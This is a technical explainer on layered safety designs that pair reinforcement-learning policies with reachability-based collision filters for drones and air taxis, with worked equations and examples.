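# Layered safety architectures that combine reachability analysis with reinforcement learning for multi-agent coordination

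## Why a learned policy is paired with a verified safety filter

A layered safety architecture controls several robots or aircraft that move through the same space. A policy learned by trial and error proposes each vehicle's next action, and a separate safety filter changes any proposal that would lead to a collision. Engineers compute the filter beforehand from a model of how the vehicles move. The policy coordinates the vehicles well but does not guarantee that they won't collide. The filter provides that guarantee under certain conditions, but it does not take the vehicles' destinations into account.

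Three small quadrotors sharing an air corridor illustrate the problem. Each must fly through the same two waypoints and then land at its own spot. They cruise at about half a metre per second, must stay half a metre apart, and receive a new command ten times a second. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with Crazyflie drones and also simulated the traffic it represents, air taxis merging into a corridor towards San Francisco. Their joint Berkeley and MIT project is the fullest worked example of the layered design.

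Air taxis leave a controller less room for error than drones do. They cruise at 110 knots (57 metres per second), cannot fly slower than 60 knots because their wings have to carry them, and brake at no more than one metre per second squared. In the Berkeley and MIT study's traffic simulations, they must stay 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart. Two air taxis flying head-on at cruising speed cover that distance in four seconds, but slowing to minimum speed takes nearly half a minute, so a controller that reacts only when the gap looks small reacts too late.

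### The terms of the problem

Each vehicle is an *agent*. Its *state* is the list of numbers that specify its situation at one instant. For an air taxi in level flight, these are two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. For a drone, they are its position and velocity in the plane. An agent's *action* is what the controller sets directly, which is turn rate and acceleration for the air taxi and acceleration in two directions for the drone. The *dynamics* are the equations that describe how the state changes under a given action. They include physical limits, such as the air taxi's inability to stop or slide sideways.

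An agent's *observation* is what it knows about the situation when it acts. In the Berkeley and MIT study, this includes the agent's own state, its next waypoint, and the relative position, speed and goal of every other agent within range, which is 4 metres for the drones and 5 kilometres for the air taxis. The *required separation* is the minimum distance that every pair of agents must keep at all times. A *near collision* is any instant at which two agents are closer than that, whether or not they touch.

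### Learning to coordinate

The *task policy* is the rule that maps an agent's observation to the action it proposes. In reinforcement learning, a program learns this rule by running many simulated trips, scoring each step with a number called the reward, and adjusting a neural network so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. The drones earn reward for approaching a waypoint with the right heading and speed, and more for reaching the goal. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole trip, so the network can learn to give way now if that saves time later.

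Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once in the same environment. This is hard because each agent's surroundings include the other agents, which are also changing. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that this breaks the assumption behind the usual convergence proofs for single-agent learning. The Berkeley and MIT study uses the same reward function to score every agent on what it observed and did.

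*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses centralized training with decentralized execution, a common pattern in which the training program uses the states of all agents together, but each trained agent runs its policy on only its own local observations. No central computer gives orders during execution. This suits aircraft, which would still have to keep clear of each other if a central traffic service failed.

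### Why a penalty for collisions is not a guarantee

Subtracting points for collisions makes a learner collide less, but it cannot rule out collisions during training, because the learner has to collide to discover the penalty. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give a small example in which two agents on a row of cells can each step left, step right or stay. Reaching an end cell earns 10 points, and a collision loses 1. The agents have to explore unsafe moves to learn what they are worth. The resulting collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they break hardware on real robots.

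A policy can still cause collisions after training, because the learner maximises an average. In the grid example, a trip with one collision still earns 9 points, which is far better than never arriving. A larger penalty changes the trade-off but does not remove it. If a collision loses 1,000 points and a bolder route gains 1 point, the bolder route still scores higher on average as long as it leads to a collision on fewer than one trip in a thousand. Raising the penalty further has a drawback, because direct penalties tend to make agents needlessly timid, as Choi and colleagues note.

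Testing also cannot replace a proof, which has to cover situations that no one thought to test. Gadipudi and colleagues count no collisions in 1,800 test episodes for policies that fly without a filter. If the episodes are independent, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one episode in 600. This bound applies only to situations like those tested. When the same researchers tested a policy trained with three agents in teams of up to twenty, it stayed free of collisions in teams of up to eight.

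### Working backwards from the collision

Reachability analysis starts from failure and works backward in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two airliners en route, where failure means coming within five miles of each other, the horizontal separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. The computation finds the states from which every available manoeuvre leads to failure a moment later, adds them to the set of failures, and repeats until the set stops growing. The final set, called the *backward reachable tube*, contains every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. From any state outside it, there is at least one way to stay safe for ever. For a car on a race track, the region of safe positions shrinks inward from the edges as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.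 The computation covers every manoeuvre that the model allows, whereas a simulation follows one trip at a time and can miss the one that ends in failure.

The standard reachability method stores a value at every point of a grid over the state space, so the number of points multiplies with each added variable. For the race car, which has five state variables, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, used a grid of about 159 million points. Two air taxis also need five variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each taxi's speed. A third taxi adds four more. Even with only 13 grid points for each of the four, the coarsest resolution in the race-car grid, 159 million points would grow to about 4.5 trillion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, unless the problem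 has special structure to exploit. The layered design therefore solves the problem for two agents rather than for the whole team.

### One pass through the layers

During flight, each agent repeats a short cycle, every tenth of a second for the drones and every second for the air taxis.

The task policy reads the observation and proposes an action. A selection step then looks up the agent's margin with each neighbour in range. The margin comes from the safety value function, a table computed before the flight that gives the smallest separation two agents will reach if both do their best to stay apart. The filter handles the neighbour with the least margin, which may not be the nearest, because a distant aircraft closing fast can leave less margin than a close one flying alongside.

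The proposed action then goes to the safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe any safety filter as having three parts: a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and a rule for intervening. Some filters leave the proposed action alone until the last moment and then take over completely. The filter in the Berkeley and MIT study intervenes more gently, searching for the action closest to the proposed one that still keeps the pair inside its safe set. If the proposed action already does this, it goes through unchanged. The agent carries out the resulting action for one interval, all the agents move, and the cycle repeats.

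Only the task policy is learned. It decides which gap to take, when to yield, and how to reach the waypoint without a detour. The safety filter, which keeps two agents apart, is derived from a model of their motion. The filter is verified, but the proof covers only one pair of agents whose real motion matches the model's equations and whose real brakes and turn rates match the assumed limits.

The selection step uses the computed table, but no theorem shows that responding to the most urgent neighbour is enough. With three agents close together, avoiding one can mean running into another. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their formal guarantees cover pairs of agents but not several engaged at once. They therefore train the policy to stay out of such crowds. *Layered-Safe-MARL* (2025), the project's web page, describes learned behaviour as the way to avoid these configurations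 and the filter as the fallback. In dense traffic, which the design is meant to handle, safety therefore depends partly on the learned policy, which has no formal guarantee.

Neither layer does well alone. When the researchers flew the drones with a policy that had trained without the filter, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were passing. The drone stayed safe but had to come round for a second attempt. The result was worse in the opposite case, when Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with a filter in place, using a standard learning algorithm, and then removed the filter. The policy collided in 98% of episodes, so good behaviour under a filter doesn't show that the policy itself has learned to be safe.

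### Where the design comes from

Aviation used layered safety systems long before robotics did. Airliners have carried an onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, since its development in the 1980s. TCAS separates aircraft vertically as a last resort and relies on each conflict involving no more than two aircraft, which earlier planning normally ensures. The Berkeley and MIT study is inspired by this arrangement and uses a learned policy for the earlier planning, because conflicts in dense air taxi traffic will not reliably be limited to two aircraft.

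The mathematics also began with aircraft. In *Conflict Resolution for Multi-Agent Hybrid Systems*, Pappas, Tomlin and Sastry (1996) proposed an architecture in which aircraft resolve potential collisions by coordinating with each other instead of waiting for a controller on the ground. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a change from straight flight to a turn. Two years later, in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry modelled avoidance manoeuvres as hybrid systems and calculated the largest set of starting conditions from which a manoeuvre is safe. The manoeuvres followed fixed rules, with no learning involved, and the guarantees held only as long as every aircraft followed those rules.

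In the 2010s researchers applied reachability analysis to single robots that learn. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) had a real quadrotor learn to control its altitude by reinforcement learning, and the result beat their hand-tuned controller. The thesis *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* describes the general method, in which a controller based on reachability analysis wraps around the learner's outputs. This is already a layered architecture, but for one robot. Its main drawback, which Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues identified early in *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes*, is that a supervisor that constrains the learner too much worsens its performance.

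*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) brought this line of work together in a safety layer that can work with any learning algorithm and intervenes only when necessary. In the experiments, a quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path near the ground without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. When the researchers turned on a fan, whose wind was not in the model, a safety layer that kept relying on the model could let the vehicle hit the ground. A version that kept checking the model against the vehicle's actual behavior moved it away in time. The experiment illustrates how the protection a verified filter provides depends on the accuracy of its model.

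The move from one learner to several came in about 2021, when ElSayed-Aly and colleagues presented what they describe as the first safety guarantees for multi-agent reinforcement learning. They used shields, which are filters built from logical rules over a coarse, discrete model of the environment. The computation needed for a single shield covering the whole team grows exponentially with the number of agents, so they also tried several shields that each cover part of the problem. The 2025 Berkeley and MIT study combined the two lines of work by placing a reachability-based filter, computed for pairs of agents and for continuous motion, under a policy that learns to coordinate many agents.

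Whether the filter has to stay on board is now an open question. Gadipudi and colleagues, also at Berkeley, use a central filter to prevent collisions during training and teach the policy to imitate it, so that the finished policy can fly without the filter. They have flown up to five Crazyflies this way. For the finished policy, they can bound how far agents may cross their safety margin and the probability of a collision. The probability bound holds only if the states used to teach the policy cover those met in flight.

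## Computing when two agents can still avoid each other

A safety filter needs the set of situations from which two agents can still avoid each other. To compute it, engineers choose a model of how each agent moves, combine the models into one for the pair, and set the required separation. They then score each possible future by the smallest distance between the agents and solve for the highest score the pair can achieve from each starting situation. If that score is below the required separation, a near collision is unavoidable.

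### Choosing a model of the motion

Choi and colleagues use two models, both much simpler than the real vehicles. They model the quadrotor as a *double integrator*, meaning that the controller sets the acceleration, which changes the velocity and, in turn, the position. Velocity stays between −1 and 1 metre per second, and acceleration does not exceed 0.5 metres per second squared. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The model ignores this, leaving an onboard flight controller to make the drone follow the commanded acceleration.

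The air taxi has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v, which change as follows:

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω, dv/dt = a

The controller sets the turn rate ω, up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second in either direction, and the acceleration a, between −1 and 2 metres per second squared. Speed stays between 30 and 90 metres per second. The turn rate is limited for passenger comfort, since a tighter turn at cruising speed would push people sideways with more than about half the force of gravity.

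With these limits, an air taxi avoids others mainly by turning. If it brakes as hard as it can for ten seconds from 57 metres per second, it travels only 50 metres less than it would have without braking. If it turns as hard as it can for the same ten seconds, it moves about 260 metres sideways. Braking alone cannot prevent a head-on collision, because two taxis at minimum speed still approach each other at 60 metres per second.

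### Describing the pair

Two air taxis have eight state variables between them, but whether they can avoid each other does not depend on where over the bay they meet or which way is north. Choi and colleagues therefore describe the situation in a frame that moves and turns with taxi 1, with the x-axis along its heading. This leaves the five variables of the relative state:

| Variable | Rate of change | Cause |
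|---|---|---|
| x, how far ahead taxi 2 is | −v₁ + v₂ cos θ + y ω₁ | Both taxis fly forward, and the frame turns with taxi 1 |
| y, how far to the left taxi 2 is | v₂ sin θ − x ω₁ | Taxi 2 flies across the frame, and the frame turns |
| θ, heading of taxi 2 minus heading of taxi 1 | ω₂ − ω₁ | Either taxi turns |
| v₁, speed of taxi 1 | a₁ | Taxi 1 speeds up or brakes |
| v₂, speed of taxi 2 | a₂ | Taxi 2 speeds up or brakes |

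The ω₁ terms in the first two rows appear because the coordinates rotate with taxi 1. When taxi 1 turns left, everything ahead of it swings to the right in those coordinates.

The study's appendix contains a mistake that could mislead anyone rebuilding the system. Converting positions into this frame requires rotating them by taxi 1's heading. The printed formula instead rotates them by the difference in headings, and it also subtracts the headings in the wrong order. The equations of motion printed below the formula match those in the table, and they follow only from the definitions given here.

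### Scoring a situation by its best outcome

Reachability analysis computes a score instead of a yes or no, so that the result also shows how narrowly a task succeeds or fails. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the general method, which is to assign a score to each possible trajectory, find the score that results when every agent acts optimally, and use it to decide whether the task is possible.

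For collision avoidance, the number is the smallest distance that ever occurs. If the pair starts in relative state s and both agents' future actions are fixed, then

J(s) = the minimum of dist(s(t)) over all times t ≥ 0

The safety value function V(s) is the largest J, in metres, that the two agents can achieve. If V is 700 metres, the two taxis can stay at least 700 metres apart forever, but they cannot maintain a larger minimum distance.

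For a required separation r, the backward reachable tube contains every state where V(s) < r, and the states where V(s) ≥ r form the pairwise safe set. The definition of V does not include r, so the same table of values works with a threshold of 500 feet or 2,200 feet, the two ends of the range that Choi and colleagues consider.

A state can be proved safe by finding one manoeuvre that keeps the agents far enough apart. For example, if two air taxis meet head-on at 57 metres per second and both turn right as hard as they can, each flies a circle with a radius of 570 metres. They stay at least 1,500 feet apart if they start turning about 1.1 kilometres from each other. V is therefore at least 1,500 feet at that distance, and it could be larger if a better manoeuvre exists. Proving that a state is unsafe is much harder because it requires ruling out infinitely many manoeuvres.

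The analysis above uses the cooperative assumption, under which both agents choose actions that keep them apart. Under the worst-case assumption, agent 2 tries to bring them as close together as possible, while agent 1 does its best to keep them apart. This is a *differential game*, in which two players act continuously on a system governed by differential equations. Its outcome, V_worst, is never larger than V, so the worst-case safe set lies inside the cooperative one.

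### Two drones in one lane

The difference between the two assumptions is easy to work out by hand for two drones flying straight at each other in a lane too narrow for passing. Each flies at 1 metre per second, can accelerate or brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, and must stay at least half a metre from the other.

If both brake, each travels one metre and stops after two seconds. Together they travel two metres, so they must start braking when they are at least 2.5 metres apart. More generally, if the gap is g metres and the drones close it at c metres per second, then V = g − c²/2. If they are already moving apart, V is g.

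If the other drone keeps coming, stopping is no longer enough, because the other drone will still hit it. The first drone has to brake for two seconds and then accelerate backwards for two more, until it is retreating at 1 metre per second and the gap stops shrinking. By then it is back where it started, and the other drone has advanced four metres. The manoeuvre therefore has to begin when the drones are 4.5 metres apart.

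The required gap depends on how far ahead one looks:

| Time looked ahead | Gap needed if both brake | Gap needed if the other keeps coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 second | 2.0 m | 2.25 m |
| 2 seconds | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 3 seconds | 2.5 m | 4.25 m |
| 4 seconds or more | 2.5 m | 4.5 m |

The unsafe region grows with the time horizon until the horizon reaches two seconds in one case and four in the other. The region computed at that horizon holds for all future time. The solver for the full problem also extends the horizon until the values stop changing.

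When the drones are between 2.5 and 4.5 metres apart, the first drone's safety depends on what the other one does. If they are 2.5 metres apart and only one brakes, they come within the half-metre limit after about 1.2 seconds, and their centres meet after about 1.6. A safety claim that uses the cooperative value therefore depends on an assumption about how the other drone's software behaves.

The worst-case answer also depends on the speed limit. Without one, the other drone could cancel any braking by accelerating just as hard, and no starting distance would be safe. Accounting for the limits raises the number of variables from four to six. The relative position and relative velocity of two drones in the plane take four variables, but they do not determine how close each drone is to its own limit, so the calculation has to track both velocities separately.

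### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

To find V, the computation works backwards in small steps. The best achievable smallest distance from now on is either the distance now or the best that the pair can achieve from wherever it is a moment later, whichever is smaller. In continuous time, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H(s, ∇V)} = 0, with V(s, T) = dist(s)

H(s, ∇V) = the maximum over a₁ and a₂ of ∇V · f(s, a₁, a₂)

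*NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2025) uses the worst-case form of this equation for robot arms that share a workspace. Its starting score is a signed distance, which is zero or negative when the arms collide, so the boundary lies at zero instead of at r. The structure is otherwise identical.

V(s, t) is the best achievable value of the smallest distance between the two agents from time t to a final time T. The condition on the right sets this value at T, where the smallest distance is the current distance. The computation starts at T and moves t backwards, covering a progressively longer period.

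The gradient ∇V lists how fast V changes with each variable of the relative state. In the lane example, an extra metre of gap adds a metre to V, while extra closing speed reduces V. The function f gives the rates of change in the air taxi table above. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the rate at which V would change as the pair moves under particular actions. The *Hamiltonian*, H, is the best such rate the agents can achieve.

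The equation takes the minimum of H and zero because a near collision cannot be undone. Without that minimum, two drones could fly through each other and still score well for being far apart afterwards. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) addressed this by letting the player who wants a collision freeze the motion at any moment. Freezing sets the rate of change in the equation to zero, and that player does so whenever H is positive.

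The lane example is consistent with the equation. For closing drones, V = g − c²/2, so V changes at a rate of 1 with the gap and −c with the closing speed. The gap shrinks at rate c, and hard braking by both drones reduces c by 1 metre per second every second. The Hamiltonian H is therefore −c + c = 0, so V no longer changes with the horizon, as expected of a settled solution. For drones that are moving apart, H is positive, the minimum replaces it with zero, and V stays equal to the current gap.

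For the air taxis, the maximisation over actions is simple because the turn rates and accelerations enter the equations separately and linearly. Let V_x, V_y and V_θ be the rates at which V changes with x, y and θ. In H, the turn rate of taxi 1 is multiplied by y·V_x − x·V_y − V_θ. If this factor is positive, the best action is a full left turn, and if it is negative, a full right turn. The best acceleration is likewise determined by the sign of its multiplier. Once V has been computed, it therefore gives an emergency manoeuvre for every state. Chen and colleagues use this manoeuvre as a fallback whenever their planner fails to find a safe path in time.

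When two taxis meet exactly head-on, both turning left is as good as both turning right, and V can have a crease there, where it has no gradient. Mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution, the *viscosity solution*, to identify the correct V despite such creases. Mitchell and colleagues proved their result for that solution.

### When the other agent is an opponent

For the worst case, the Hamiltonian becomes

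H(s, ∇V) = the maximum over a₁ of the minimum over a₂ of ∇V · f(s, a₁, a₂)

Agent 2 now picks the action that lowers V fastest. In the air taxi equations, the only change is that taxi 2 uses its turn rate and acceleration to lower V instead of raising it.

A game also needs a rule for what each player knows about the other's actions. Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent respond to agent 1's past and current actions, but not its future ones. They deliberately gave the opponent this slight advantage because, if the model has to favour one side, overestimating the unsafe set is better than underestimating it. The CMU Intent Lab notes on its website that the advantage disappears when the two players' actions enter the dynamics separately, as they do in both the Berkeley and MIT models.

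The worst-case assumption can be very pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues note that it lets an uncertain quantity jump from one extreme to the other at any moment, even if the quantity barely changes in practice. For another aircraft, it means the pilot flies perfectly and is trying to cause a collision. But it requires no knowledge of what the other agent intends. Chen and colleagues assume that each robot arm knows how the others can move but has no access to their control policies, and they also test an arm that ignores its neighbours. An arm could realistically fail this way, and the cooperative value offers no protection against it.

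The worst-case value also gives the potential conflict range, the distance beyond which two agents are always safe from each other. This range helps to decide when a third agent matters.

### Why the method stops at pairs

Except in simple cases like the lane, the equation has no solution that can be written down, so a computer approximates the solution on a grid. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, implement the standard method. The program first stores the current distance at every grid point. It then estimates the gradient at each point from the neighbouring values, computes H, and moves back by one short time step. Finally, it keeps the smaller of the old and new values, which implements the minimum with zero. The time step must be short enough that a change travels less than one grid cell per step, so a finer grid also needs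 more steps.

Choi and colleagues solved the five-variable air taxi problem with hj_reachability, an open-source library from Stanford, within an hour on a single Nvidia RTX A4500 graphics card. The computation is done once, before the flight, so the time it takes matters little.

Adding a third taxi makes the grid much larger. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid for two taxis, which has five variables, contains 50⁵, or about 3×10⁸, points and takes up 1.25 gigabytes at four bytes per value. The grid for three taxis, which has nine variables, contains 50⁹, or about 2×10¹⁵, points and takes up nearly eight million gigabytes. If the calculation for two taxis took an hour, the one for three would take more than 700 years on the same hardware.

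Faster computers help only to a limited extent. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three variables and called four or five "slow but feasible". Weekly and Bayen now solve a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, with 31 points per variable. Using 51 points per variable gives seven times as many points in total but takes more than thirteen times as long, largely because the finer grid also needs more time steps. Weekly and Bayen write that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants".

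A solver this fast can also recompute a small problem during the flight when the wind or the vehicle's behaviour changes, whereas a table computed beforehand is still based on the old assumptions. It is not fast enough to include a third taxi in the computation. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, as Chen and colleagues do for two arms with twelve joints in total, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

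### What "verified" means for a table of numbers

The theorem that separates safe states from unsafe ones applies to the exact solution of the equation, but the vehicle uses an approximation. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that the usual grid solvers do not generally account for the error that the grid introduces. The solvers' results become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and on any real grid they may classify some unsafe states as safe. Mitchell and colleagues had acknowledged in 2005 that their numerical method did not guarantee that its errors would be on the safe side. Choi and colleagues contrast their "exact computation" with learned value functions, but calling the computation exact does not bound the grid error.

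In practice the error can be small. Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a two-vehicle collision problem with three state variables, for which a formula gives the true answer, and reported errors smaller than the grid spacing. On the same problem, the results from Weekly and Bayen's solver and the Stanford library differ in only four of about 11,200 unsafe cells.

In their four-variable test, with both programs at default settings, Weekly and Bayen's solver found an unsafe set about 7% smaller than the Stanford library did. Most of the difference came from how the two programs estimate values just beyond the edge of the grid, which matters when the unsafe set reaches that edge. The rest came from a smoothing term that keeps the calculation stable. When both settings were aligned, the difference fell below 1%. Neither program had a bug, but at default settings a filter built from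 one would have allowed states that a filter built from the other would have forbidden. Agreement after alignment doesn't prove that either program is right, because two programs that use the same scheme share its errors.

Refining the grid until the boundary stops moving is a better test. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) compares two computations of the same boundary on grids from 50 to 300 points per axis. The largest gap between them shrinks steadily and drops below the grid spacing at 300 points. But that problem has two main variables, while the air taxi pair has five. A five-variable grid with 300 points per axis would have more than two trillion points.

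Rounding and a missing condition in the underlying theorem can cause smaller errors at the boundary. Weekly and Bayen found that lower-precision arithmetic changed up to 0.1% of the unsafe cells in four dimensions, and they recommend treating a thin band around the boundary as uncertain. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show that the 2005 theorem lacks a condition: if the opponent can cause two velocities, it must also be able to cause any mixture of them. In their counterexample, the opponent can push only fully left or fully right, and a state counts as lost under the old theorem even though the controller can escape from it. The drone and air taxi models satisfy the condition because their controls can take any value between the limits and enter the equations linearly. The corrected theorem also counts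 exactly the minimum separation as a failure in the worst-case game, so the safe set should require more than the minimum. The researchers do not consider these problems with the theorem an immediate concern for practitioners.

A safety margin can cover all these errors if someone can prove a limit on their size. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which estimates the value function by random sampling, shows how to classify states with such a margin. If the error is at most E, a state is classed as safe when the estimate is more than E above the threshold, unsafe when it is more than E below, and undecided otherwise. In the lane example, an error bound of 0.1 metres would raise the starting distance for two braking drones from 2.5 to 2.6 metres. Because the samples are random, the guarantee in *HJ-Gauss* holds only with a chosen probability.

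Tabbara and colleagues instead account for the error in the calculation itself. They treat each grid cell as a block of states and compute a region that contains every place the block could go in one time step. The worst case within that region gives a lower bound on the true value, and a state whose lower bound is above the threshold is safe however coarse the grid is. Where the bounds do not show whether a cell is safe, the program splits the cell and tries again. They tested the method on systems with up to five variables, the same number as in the air taxi problem.

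The method would not directly replace the study's solver, though. It checks the distance only at discrete time steps, and two taxis flying head-on at cruising speed close 114 metres in the one second between commands. It also does not model an opponent, so it could bound the cooperative value, where both taxis are treated as one system under common control, but not the worst-case value.

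## Turning the computation into a filter on actions

A vehicle needs a rule for using the safety value function V in flight to change the actions its task policy proposes. A *switching filter* leaves every proposed action unchanged until the pair of vehicles reaches the edge of its safe set, then substitutes the avoidance manoeuvre given by V. A *barrier filter* intervenes earlier and more gently, because it limits how fast the pair may approach the edge.

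At full speed, the two drones in the narrow lane must start braking by the time they are 2.5 metres apart. If their policies command them to hold that speed, a switching filter lets them continue to that point and then makes them brake as hard as they can. A barrier filter makes them brake sooner, and lightly at first.

The switching filter interferes as rarely as possible, so engineers also call it "least restrictive". But it relies on V at the edge, where there is no room to correct an error. Choi, Lee and colleagues warn in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) that it can produce jerky motion and is prone to errors in the numerically computed gradient.

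*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the switching and barrier filters on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning pushed the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot avoided failure in 16% of runs without a filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with the barrier filter. The switching filter also switched repeatedly between the walking policy and the fallback, so the robot often made little progress. Both filters relied on learned approximations. With an exact value function and continuously updated actions, both would protect the same set of states, so the result is mainly evidence about how well each one tolerates errors, which also occur in a table computed on a grid.

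### The barrier condition

Let B be the pair's safety margin, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The barrier filter requires

dB/dt ≥ −γB

The *gain* γ, measured per second, sets how quickly the pair may use up its remaining margin B. The product e^(γt)·B has the derivative e^(γt)·(dB/dt + γB), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls, so B(t) ≥ B(0)·e^(−γt). A positive margin can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it, so the safe set is forward invariant.

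The margin changes because the relative state s changes, at the rates f(s, a₁, a₂) that the actions produce. Written out for actions, the requirement becomes the *barrier condition*:

∇B(s) · f(s, a₁, a₂) + γB(s) ≥ 0

A control barrier function is a B for which some allowed action always satisfies this condition. Finding one is difficult. The obvious candidate, distance minus required separation, fails in the lane. If d is the distance and c is the closing speed, this candidate is B = d − 0.5, which falls at rate c however hard the drones brake, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. When d is 2 metres, c is 2 metres per second and the gain is 1, B falls at 2 metres per second but the condition allows at most 1.5, so no action can satisfy it.

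Limits on the controls can also invalidate a hand-made barrier function. Oh and colleagues found that a published one for an inverted pendulum was no longer valid once they limited the control input.

The value function avoids both problems. The barrier function is B = V − r, where r is the required separation. In the settled solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the Hamiltonian is never negative, so wherever V has a gradient, some pair of allowed actions keeps V from falling. Then dB/dt ≥ 0, which satisfies the barrier condition at any point in the safe set for any positive gain. Choi, Lee and colleagues made this connection in 2021 and named the result a control barrier-value function. It covers the whole pairwise safe set, whereas a hand-made function often covers only part of it.

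### The head-on case with numbers

In the lane, V = d − c²/2 while the drones are closing, so

B = d − 0.5 − c²/2

Let b be the braking of both drones added together, at most 1 metre per second squared. The distance shrinks at rate c and the closing speed at rate b, so dB/dt = −c + cb. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for b gives

b ≥ 1 − γB/c

At d = 3.5 metres and c = 2 metres per second, B is 1 metre. With a gain of 1, the pair must brake by at least 0.5 metres per second squared in total, or 0.25 each if both policies proposed to hold speed. At B = 0, the formula gives b ≥ 1, so both must brake fully.

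The gain determines how early this starts. The table assumes that both drones fly at 1 metre per second and that their proposed actions would keep them at that speed.

| Gain (per second) | Distance at which braking starts | Total braking required at 3.5 m and full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10.5 m | 0.875 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 6.5 m | 0.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 4.5 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 3.5 m | none |
| 10 | 2.7 m | none |

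As the gain grows, the starting distance approaches 2.5 metres and the barrier filter turns into the switching filter. At zero gain the filter never allows the margin to shrink, so drones approaching each other would have to brake fully at any distance.

With a gain of 1, the drones are about 2.6 metres apart one second after braking starts. They are still closing at 1.7 metres per second, and the total braking has risen to about 0.56. If the policies keep proposing to hold speed, the drones creep towards the half-metre limit without ever reaching it, so they stay safe but neither gets through.

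The 2021 definition of a control barrier-value function is more general than V − r. Choi, Lee and colleagues build the gain into the computation by multiplying each future margin by e^(γt), where t is the time until it occurs, before taking the minimum. The Berkeley and MIT study uses plain V − r, the special case with zero gain in the computation, and applies a positive gain only in the filter. Both versions give the same safe set but require different braking. In the lane, with a gain of 1, the built-in version requires no braking until the drones are about 2.9 metres apart, then full braking at once. The plain version requires braking from 4.5 metres, and the braking builds up gradually.

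The built-in version restricts the task policy less. Choi, Lee and colleagues tested it with gains of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 on a double integrator that drifted by up to 0.2 metres per second. Only the run with a gain of 0.5 reached its target.

### The optimization each agent solves

Many actions can satisfy the barrier condition, and the filter picks the ones closest to what the task policies proposed. If the proposals are p₁ and p₂, the cooperative filter in the Berkeley and MIT study finds the actions a₁ and a₂ that

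minimise ‖a₁ − p₁‖² + ‖a₂ − p₂‖²

subject to ∇B(s) · f(s, a₁, a₂) + γB(s) ≥ 0, with both actions within their limits.

Each agent solves this same problem on its own computer, carries out its own half of the answer and discards the other half.

In both vehicle models, the actions enter the equations of motion linearly and have linear limits. The problem is therefore a *quadratic program*, which minimises a quadratic expression under linear constraints. The gradient, the margin and the current speeds are fixed when the problem is solved, so the barrier condition is a single linear inequality that separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. The filter replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest allowed action. Standard software solves such small problems fast enough to filter every command.

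The filter splits any shortfall in braking equally between the two drones, so a drone that offers to brake more than its neighbour also ends up braking more. Suppose the drones at 3.5 metres need 0.5 of total braking, and drone 1 proposes 0.4 while drone 2 proposes none. The filter splits the remaining 0.1, so drone 1 brakes at 0.45 and drone 2 at 0.05. A learned policy could exploit this by proposing no braking and leaving most of the braking to its neighbour.

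Units also affect which action the filter chooses. An air taxi's action combines a turn rate in radians per second with an acceleration in metres per second squared, and the printed formula adds their squares without weights. Going from straight flight to the tightest turn then adds 0.01 to the total, while braking at the limit adds 1. Unless the software rescales the two, the filter barely penalizes turning compared with braking. This preference comes from the choice of units, but it is reasonable for air taxis because turning avoids conflicts much better than braking.

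### What the filter needs to know about the other agent

The two computers reach matching answers only if they start from the same data, including both proposed actions. An agent can observe its neighbour's position and speed, but not the action the neighbour's policy has just proposed, which the filter has not yet carried out.

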